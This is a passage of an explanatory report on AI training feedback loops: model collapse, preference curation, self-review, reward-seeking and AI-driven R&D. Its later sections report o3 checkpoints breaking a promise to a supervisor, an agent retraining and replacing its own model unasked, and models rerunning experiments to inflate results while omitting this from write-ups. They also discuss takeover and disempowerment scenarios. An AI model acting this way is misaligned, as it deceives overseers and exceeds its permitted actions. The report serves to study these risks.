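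The method mostly makes a model more confident in answers it already favours. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. Training strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong, in 22 cases, and changed whether the answer was correct in only three. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that self-training also reduced accuracy from 60.3% to 52.6% when a separate scoring model chose the best of 32 answers. This was probably because the trained model produced fewer distinct answers to choose from. A bonus for exploration recovered just over half of the loss.

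Self-judging held up much better when checking an answer was easier than finding one. In the number puzzle Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to do but takes only arithmetic to check. In a study by He and colleagues, models checked their own Countdown solutions and kept improving. Their judgments became less accurate around step 200, as training exploited gaps in the checking, but then recovered. Code that must pass a test is also easier to check than to write, but there is no such advantage in judging whether advice was good for a distressed user or whether a polite customer was satisfied. Even Qwen3-32B, which labelled training data for Kongsilp's third judge, classified about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, although it had written those reactions itself.

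A larger judge that changes along with the model could still drift. *What Is Missing* (2026) hypothesizes that a frozen judge, even a weaker one, may make training more stable because training can't alter its standards. Kongsilp's results partly support this, since the first frozen judge was about 83% accurate on both day 0 and day 14. But runs with the third frozen judge ended up no better than self-judging by day 60, so a stable judge isn't enough if it accepts too few lessons.

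*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that adding a second model as a checker doesn't solve the problem either, because the two models tend to settle into tacit cooperation. The paper calls for selection based on something outside both models, such as whether a program runs. Yang and colleagues warn that a rising internal reward can hide such failures. In a study cited in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while its accuracy on hidden answers stayed the same.

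Chen and colleagues also reviewed 90 studies of AI systems that their creators describe as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the result on tasks that had played no part in choosing the changes, and only 22% repeated the whole loop at least twice and tested each result. A single run can be badly misleading. With Kongsilp's second frozen judge, for example, the same procedure produced two assistants that scored above 50 and three that almost never bought anything.

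## What happens when models are trained on text that models wrote?

Much of the data that users send back to an AI company is the AI's own work. For example, a programmer keeps an edit that Composer wrote, or a student pastes a chatbot's essay into a new conversation to have it shortened. Other output returns through the web. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how these enlarged pictures ended up in JourneyDB, a dataset that developers can train on.

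When developers train models partly on the output of earlier models, repeating this over many rounds can cause model collapse, in which models first lose rare cases and later lose quality. Users add some information when they choose or edit an output, but collapse can happen without any users.

### Refitting a bell curve

Theorists often replace the language model with a normal distribution, the bell curve, so they can work out exactly what happens. In each round, software draws 100 numbers from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the numbers. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve under which those numbers are most probable. For a bell curve, that means using the average of the 100 numbers as the mean and their average squared distance from that mean as the variance.

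The fitted variance comes out slightly too small on average. The average of a sample sits in the middle of that sample, so the numbers lie closer to it than to the true mean. With $n$ samples,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2_{t+1}\right] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2_t$$

With 100 samples per round, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. It falls to $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of its original value after 100 rounds, and to less than 1% after 500.

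A typical run keeps less variance than this average, because a few runs that keep much more pull the average up. In the median run, about 13% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. Statisticians often divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ to remove the bias, but the median still falls to about 36%. Random errors multiply from round to round, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the variance. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the spread shrinks to zero in roughly $n$ rounds, so larger samples delay the collapse without preventing it.

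Words can disappear entirely. Suppose a word occurs once in a text of a million words, and software generates a new million words at the observed frequencies. The chance that the word is missing from the new text is about 37%. If it is missing, its estimated frequency becomes zero, and no later round can bring it back. A word that occurred ten times has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of disappearing in the first round. Suresh and colleagues found that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

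Real language models give some probability even to words absent from their training data, which should slow the loss of rare words. But collapse still affects rare material most. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on a synthetic-text detector, cites theoretical work in which the rare end of the distribution is cut off while the rest remains.

Collapse looks different in different kinds of data. The composer Alvin Lucier made his 1969 piece *I Am Sitting in a Room* by recording some spoken sentences, playing the tape aloud, recording that, and repeating the process until mostly the room's resonant tones remained. Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, argue that image models can behave similarly when the long-run result does not depend on the starting data and each round shrinks the variation in most directions. When they retrained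 models only on the previous model's pictures of handwritten digits, the digits became repetitive but stayed recognisable. With photographs of varied objects, the pictures lost most of their meaning within five rounds and drifted towards textures and blobs of colour.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues began the systematic study of collapse with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They tested the language model OPT and two simpler kinds of model. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026), errors built up in these tests, rare events disappeared for good, and preventing this required regularly adding fresh human data.

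In many early studies, as in the bell-curve example, researchers discarded the old data every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if developers keep it. They trained a series of small language models, with between 9 million and 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original set. The researchers then trained the next model from scratch, either on the new stories alone or on the new stories and all the earlier ones.

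When new stories replaced old ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting real test stories. By the eighth round, one model produced the nonsense phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When new stories were added to the old ones, the later models did as well as the first one or better. The larger amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of only new stories also got worse, though more slowly.

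Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain this with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round adds a fresh random error. If new data replace the old, the errors simply add up. If the data accumulate, the batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks by a factor of $i^2$. The total error, measured in multiples of the first model's, is then

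$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

however many rounds follow.

| Training data in each round | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest output only, same amount each time | 10 | 100 |
| Newest output only, but more of it each time | About 2.9 | About 5.2 |
| The original data and all output so far | About 1.5 | About 1.6 |

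Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly in a similar experiment with pictures of faces, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses. An error with an upper limit can still make a model worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a developer who accumulates too much synthetic data ends up with a worse model than one who trains on real data alone.

Some of the disagreement about collapse comes from different definitions of the word. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it only for error that grows without limit. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which performance drops even when only a small fraction of the data is synthetic. Both findings can be true, since a model can lose some accuracy and then stop getting worse.

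For language models trained on the web, accumulation is the more realistic assumption. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, presumably adding to the earlier data. Fast retraining loops are closer to replacement. Each update of Cursor Tab, for example, uses only the newest reactions. Unlike in the bell curve example, though, each update adjusts the existing weights instead of starting from scratch, and users' reactions add information that the model didn't have. Both differences probably help.

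### How much human data is enough?

Web data come unlabelled, so a developer who adds a new batch often doesn't know which parts a model wrote. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out exactly when a bell curve survives this. All data accumulate, and in round $t$ a share $\alpha_t$ of the new batch is synthetic. The fitted curve converges to the true one if, and only if,

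$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

where $n_t$ is the size of the new batch and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the whole collection after adding it. Each term is the real share of the batch multiplied by the batch's share of the collection, so it measures how much fresh real information that round contributes. Those contributions must add up to infinity.

With batches of equal size, each new batch makes up roughly $1/t$ of the collection. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is about $0.01 \times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots)$, which grows without limit, so the curve eventually becomes exact. This still happens if the real share falls towards zero slowly enough. If it falls as fast as $1/t$, the terms shrink like $1/t^2$, so the sum stays finite and the error never disappears. With no new real data, the expected squared error of the mean stays within twice its value after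 the first round.

Reducing the error can take far more data when most of each batch is synthetic. When less than half is synthetic, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, so halving the squared error takes about twice as much data. At 90% synthetic it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about $10^{15}$ times. In one simulated setting with 90% synthetic data, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall. A million samples, 90 to 95% of them synthetic, would have been about a thousand times more useful if software could have picked out the real ones.

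*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data don't stop collapse. The two claims are compatible if real data prevent collapse only after more rounds than anyone runs, or only when developers also keep the old data. Turgeman and Tirer's own test with an image generator offers some evidence of the gap between the theorem and practice. The generator's images improved on their initial quality at every mix that included some real images, but the improvement stopped partway when most of each batch was synthetic.

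### When people pick the outputs

So far the new data have been random samples of a model's output. Ferbach and colleagues studied what changes when users choose the samples. The model generates $K$ candidates, and a user picks candidate $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where the reward $r(x)$ measures how much users like $x$. The next model trains only on the picks. No one trains a reward model, and the training data don't record which candidates users rejected.

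If $K$ is large, one round changes the probability $p_t(x)$ of producing output $x$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

Outputs that users like more than average become more common, by the same compounding that spread the flattering opening line. After $t$ rounds, the original probabilities have been multiplied by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, up to a constant factor. Ordinary RLHF with a penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model multiplies them by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Retraining on users' picks for $t$ rounds is therefore equivalent to RLHF with a penalty of $1/t$. A company that does this is doing preference training, whether or not it intends to, and the effective penalty shrinks every round.

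The loss of diversity follows from a second result. The average of $e^r$ rises every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the original model could reach. Improvement needs variation in how much users like the outputs, and it uses that variation up. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to producing only top-reward outputs. Outputs that tie for the top keep their original proportions, so the result can still be varied if people like many things equally.

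An extreme case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 10% of a generator's pictures are watercolours, each user sees four pictures, and everyone picks a watercolour whenever one appears. The chance that at least one of the four is a watercolour is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, so watercolours make up 34% of the next training set. The share reaches 81% after the second round and 99.9% after the third. With milder preferences, the share still approaches 100%, but more slowly.

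Adding real data limits the damage but doesn't remove the bias. If half of every training set in this example is original pictures, watercolours settle at about 52% of the output, five times their original share. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that a model trained partly on real data stays within a limited distance of the original model while still scoring higher on what users like. Anyone who wants a model that pleases its users might consider that a good outcome.

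Retraining on users' picks works less well if some of the users are hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeatedly retrained an image generator on simulated picks, and the generator produced more and more aeroplanes, the category with the highest reward. When some picks were malicious, a limited amount of real data wasn't enough to protect the model.

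The theorem also assumes that people's tastes stay fixed while the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets preferences and the model change together. Preferences can then drift, and diversity can collapse. The paper proposes choosing the real data deliberately to steer where preferences and the model end up. Its tests used image and text generators with modelled preferences, so they can't show how far real tastes would move.

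### Two models with different users

With a single model, more picking by its users brings it closer to what they want. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that this can fail when two models train on each other's output, as models that learn from the web do. If $\lambda$ is the share of human-picked data in the first model's training set, the effect of a little more picking on its long-run score $J$ with its own users is

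$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \lambda} = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\left\langle \nabla J,\; S\,g \right\rangle$$

Here $g$ is the direction in which the picked data push the model's weights, and $\nabla J$ is the direction that would please its users most. The matrix $S$ represents how the push changes as it passes back and forth between the two models. If $Sg$ points away from $\nabla J$, more picking makes the model worse for the people doing the picking. Zhang and colleagues prove that picking helps when $g$ is close enough to the direction of $\nabla J$ and the other model doesn't distort it too much.

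The paper's example is a caption writer and an image generator that learn from each other. Suppose that captions have two traits, vividness and length, and that users care only about vividness. The captions they pick are one unit more vivid but happen to be one unit shorter. Because of how the image model responds, each unit of length lost also reduces vividness by 1.5 units. Once the models settle at a stable point, the net change in vividness is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. With the paper's numbers, models that retrained fully each round would swing further and further from this point, so the example applies only if the updates are small enough for the models to reach it.

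Zhang and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with two image generators. In place of users, software picked warm-toned pictures for one model and cool-toned pictures for the other. At first, half of each training set was real and half was picked. The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 extra picked pictures a round. The extra pictures made its output warmer when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. When the cool model supplied more, they made its output less warm, partly because they included pictures chosen for their cool tones.

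The two preferences were designed to conflict directly, and most real disagreements are milder. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little research has examined the long-term effects of models training on one another's data.

### Code models that review their own code

Software teams normally require new code to pass tests and a review by another programmer before it enters their shared codebase. But AI tools now write code faster than people can review it, and AI systems do some of the reviewing. Song and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains repeatedly on code that it has written and approved itself.

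Four open models each went through five rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. Two filters used fixed rules. One required the code to compile, and the other rejected short or repetitive code. Two others relied on the model's own judgement. One kept the quarter of programs the model found most probable, and the other kept the quarter it rated most clearly as "good" rather than "bad". The table gives the share of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a programming test.

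| Model | Before | No filter | Better fixed rule | Better self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion weights) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended below its starting point under every filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs a check from outside the model. They prove that if a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, filtering by that score is the same as not filtering. Their results support the conclusion only partly, because self-review gave the best final score for three of the four models on this test. Self-review did worse on a second test, MBPP+, where StarCoder2 fell from 49.2% to 6.6% with self-review and to 17.2% with no filter.

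The fixed rules were also weak. After five rounds, 90% of the programs that passed Qwen's compile check ran successfully, compared with 32% of those Qwen had approved itself. But a program can run and still give the wrong answer, and none of the four filters checked whether the answers were right. In a separate test, replacing 5% of the training data with freshly verified examples didn't help either.

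Repetition may not be the main cause of the decline. With no filter, well over half of the total decline in SantaCoder and StarCoder2 came in the first round, before errors had much chance to build up. Training any of these models just once on 5,000 mediocre programs might do similar damage. A comparison with the same amount of training on human-written code would help separate the two effects.

### OpenAI's goblins

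OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare public account of a habit that spread through several generations of a deployed model. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to check for those words too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, where a single "little goblin" could be charming, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed by the increase.

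The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the instructions for one of them, "Nerdy", called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, Nerdy used the word nearly 80 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness, and the signal counted creature metaphors as playful.

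OpenAI applied that reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy character. But as the words became more common in the Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. A model uses the same weights for every personality, so rewarding it in one can change how it writes in the others.

Reusing the model's output as training data then reinforced the habit. OpenAI trains later models partly on answers that earlier ones produced during reinforcement learning. Some of those answers mentioned goblins, so supervised fine-tuning taught the next model to mention them more often. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

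OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions. Reverting to the previous model had ended the GPT-4o episode in about a day, but it would have helped less here because the previous model had the same problem.

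This loop ran mostly inside OpenAI, which designed the reward and fed its models' answers back into training. Users chose the Nerdy personality and complained about the results, but OpenAI doesn't attribute the habit to their ratings or conversations. A company that stopped training on user data could still have the same problem.

The goblins were harmless and easy to search for. If the reward had instead favoured a slightly overconfident tone, that tone could have spread by the same route and been harder to notice, because there would have been no single word to count and nothing odd enough for employees to joke about.

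### Have deployed models collapsed?

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of model collapse in a deployed frontier model. Turgeman and Tirer start from the observation that generative models continue to improve dramatically even though developers still train them on uncurated web data. This improvement is strong evidence against the version of collapse in which each generation is generally worse than the last. Accumulated data, new human writing and careful selection of synthetic examples could all help explain the improvement.

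The goblin case isn't an example of collapse either, because collapse makes rare words rarer and OpenAI's reward made a rare word common. It fits Ferbach and colleagues' theorem better, though a reward signal made the selection instead of people. The case does show that model-written training data can carry an unwanted trait from one frontier model to the next.

Collapse should appear first in rare material, and improving averages are weaker evidence about that material. If a model got much worse on a few unusual subjects, its average would barely change. Vats and colleagues predict that models from developers who start later, with more synthetic data in their training sets, will lose rare concepts that earlier developers' models kept. Testing this on commercial models would require knowing how much of their training text came from other models, which companies seldom disclose.

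## Could such a loop cause catastrophic or irreversible harm?

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users within days because it had kept the previous version. To cause irreversible harm, a feedback loop would have to change something that restoring an old model can't fix, such as what people believe or how much say they have over the economy and government. A loop could also produce a model that behaves well only when doing so seems likely to be rewarded, which would be hard to correct because the model would pass most tests. Researchers have studied all of these possibilities, but there is less evidence about the larger harms.

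| Possible harm | Shown | Modelled | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs become entrenched | Chat users' topics narrowed faster after some GPT version changes | Too much mutual trust keeps people and an AI from reaching the truth | Real populations get stuck for good |
| People lose influence over society | AI does some work that people used to do | Very little, since the main argument is verbal | The loss is permanent and threatens survival |
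| Models pursue reward itself | One model did so more as its training went on | Varied training favours strategies that earn reward everywhere | Models turn against people once nobody is checking |
| AI takes over its own development | AI speeds up research that people direct | Progress could feed on itself under some assumptions | People can no longer stop it |

### Could people and AI lock in a false belief?

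In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that a language model learns people's beliefs, strengthens those beliefs by repeating them in a way that seems authoritative, and then learns the strengthened beliefs from the same people. They predict that a population will eventually settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, each person takes a new, imperfect measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate. The AI then combines the people's revised estimates. Neither side allows for the fact that the other's estimate already includes its own, so both count the same evidence repeatedly, as the AI model did when Cleo repeated Ava's report about the valve.

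Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's report and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. With $N-1$ people, the group never reaches the true value if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

and always gets there in the end if the product is 1 or less. With 100 people, both weights only have to exceed 0.1. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users might seem to put it far above the threshold, but Qiu and colleagues note that people's trust in each report tends to shrink as the group grows.

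Above the threshold, repetition builds confidence faster than new measurements do. If the product is 1.1, repetition increases the influence of old evidence by about 5% a round. Measurements from the first 15 rounds then carry about half of the total weight, no matter how many more measurements people take.

"False" can mean only slightly wrong here. With 100 people and a product of 1.1, the group's final estimate is effectively an average of a few thousand early measurements, so its error would typically be about 2% of a single measurement's error. Lock-in would do much more damage if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction, as it did when the Sun seemed to circle the Earth. The model leaves this out because it assumes people's errors are independent.

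Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their equations it lasts only while people trust the AI enough. If people gave the AI's estimate a fifth less weight, the product would fall from 1.1 to 0.88. The old consensus would then lose influence every round, and new measurements would eventually correct it.

The researchers also simulated the loop using 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debate forum and consulted a supposed expert, which was another copy summarising the group's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. But the copies received no new facts, and the researchers told them how much to trust the expert, so the simulation shows what can happen when nothing counteracts the loop.

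### What do real chats show?

The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT models on one website over a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged millions of ideas from these chats in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches, and measured how far apart the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if retraining narrows people's thinking, the diversity of users' ideas should turn downwards whenever the site switched to a newer GPT version. Other influences mostly change gradually, so they are less likely to cause a sudden turn at the time of a switch.

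On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three version changes that could be tested. Over the whole year, it fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures, but only two of these differences were statistically significant.

These results don't establish that anyone's beliefs changed. A person who stops asking a chatbot about religion may hold the same religious views as before. New versions also differ in many ways besides having newer training data. If one became better at coding or more reluctant to discuss politics, users might bring it a narrower range of subjects for that reason alone. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. A year of data can't show that a change is permanent.

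Other evidence is mixed. People in Glickman and Sharot's experiment picked up a network's bias within a single session, but in Velez and colleagues' study, eight weeks of persuasion during ordinary chatbot use barely changed political opinions. Together with the WildChat results, these findings make some narrowing plausible, but that would be far less severe than a whole population holding a false belief it can't give up.

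### Could people gradually lose control?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system staging a takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, governments could rely on taxes from AI companies instead, and strikes and boycotts would lose much of their force.

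The losses would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of that money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to use politics to protect their place in the economy. In the milder version of this future, people stay wealthy but have less and less say in decisions. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

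Retraining on user data is a small-scale parallel to this argument, though not central to it. People influence today's models partly because the models learn from what people do. As agents shop, write and program on people's behalf, more of the recorded behaviour will come from software, and people could lose some of that influence without anyone deciding to take it away.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to those that don't. The pressure to loosen oversight would be strongest in fast loops like Composer's, and much weaker where a model goes out of date slowly.

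One critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that gradual scenarios assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. Mass unemployment or a political backlash might well interrupt that progress. People who lost their jobs could still vote to tax or restrict AI before their influence disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI-funded companies could shape politics first.

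Oil-rich countries are a rough comparison. Many governments funded mainly by oil give their citizens little say, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people if they are in place early enough. But an oil-funded state still needs people as soldiers, officials and workers, and advanced AI might remove that need too.

The argument concerns whole societies over a long period, and nobody has tested it directly. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on how to estimate the degree of disempowerment. Without a way to estimate this, it is hard to say what evidence would show that the process had begun.

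### Does repeated training produce models that seek reward?

Composer exploited particular flaws in its reward. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader (whatever scores its answers) rewards and providing it, regardless of what users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

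The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, told the two apart by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy tends to use the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model is probably reward-seeking.

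They applied this test to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, the checkpoints' behaviour changed much less over the run. Training had therefore made o3 more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to any preference it had read about.

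A second experiment tested honesty. To take part, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

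The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the 9% figure is more revealing. The model could keep its word, but it mostly did so when it thought the grader wanted honesty.

All the o3 results come from a single training run, and on two of the four main coding tests the increase was small or uncertain. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a student project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

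### Why might selection favour reward-seeking?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, which describes a simpler model, makes a similar prediction.

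Training on many kinds of task can make reward-seeking more common than a trick that works on only one kind, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the trick starts out 100 times as common as reward-seeking, which works on every kind of task, and each update makes whatever earned the reward 1% more common relative to everything else. If training uses only the kind of task on which the trick works, every update favours both equally, and the trick stays 100 times as common. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, including that one, the trick benefits from only 100 of them. The other 900 multiply reward-seeking's frequency relative to the trick by about 7,700, which leaves reward-seeking about 77 times as common.

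Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues studied live user data, so their work doesn't show that training on thumbs-up ratings or follow-up messages produces reward-seeking. But users want many different things, so by the same reasoning a general strategy of working out what each user wants to hear might spread. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users did learn to tell which ones would reward harmful advice. It is still conjecture that a deployed chatbot would learn a general version of this.

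The same selection can also spread good behaviour. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded an open model for traits such as truthfulness, and the model also improved on separate alignment tests. They got much weaker results with other models.

Developers may also be able to predict which behaviours a reward will spread before they use it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equation, inspired by population genetics, that combines how common a behaviour already is with how much extra reward it earns. The equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. A version of the equation for the reward itself predicted how much scores would rise, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 training runs. These results are encouraging, but developers can only predict the spread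 of behaviours that someone has thought to measure.

The idea that this behaviour could lead to catastrophe is also conjecture. A model that keeps its promises only for the grader might stop keeping them once it realised nobody was grading it, and Højmark and colleagues warn that an extreme reward-seeker might even try to take control of the reward process. Breaking a promise about a file-editing tool is much less serious, but it suggests that good test results may not carry over to situations where the model expects no grader.

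### What if AI starts or designs the retraining?

In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported a controlled experiment in which an agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced its own model without being told to. An agent with that much access could bypass pre-release checks that cover only a company's planned retraining. It could also accidentally make a model less safe, as Shao and colleagues found when they set up agents to train themselves.

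A loop in which a model judges itself by no outside standard may drift in many directions. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project in which a small model chose the reward for each of its own answers, with no criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model but ended with different behaviour. Some versions claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and one learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. These results give no particular reason to expect a drift towards seizing power.

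AI now does much of the work of building AI at the leading companies. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

This help already seems to make a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the independent evaluator METR estimated AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed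 its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

AI still did poorly when it had to run a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips. Their task was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After allowing for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques, while Fable's method achieved no improvement.

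Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make their methods look better, and their write-ups mostly left this out. A company that let AI run its training research unsupervised would therefore risk adopting changes that don't work and being told that they do. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still fell short of it.

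The estimate of doubled speed and the poor test results are compatible, because AI can greatly speed up research by doing the engineering while people choose the ideas and check the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly finds that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes improve how they make further ones, but that no study has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

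Researchers disagree about what would happen if AI took over the rest of AI research and development. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that progress could then keep accelerating, and they consider whether shortages of computing power or the time needed to train each new system would slow it down. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports that experts at a 2025 workshop agreed on some parts of the question and disagreed on others. For retraining on user data, the main worry is that the people who now write the tests and repair the rewards might leave that work to the systems they are testing.

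### What could stop a runaway loop?

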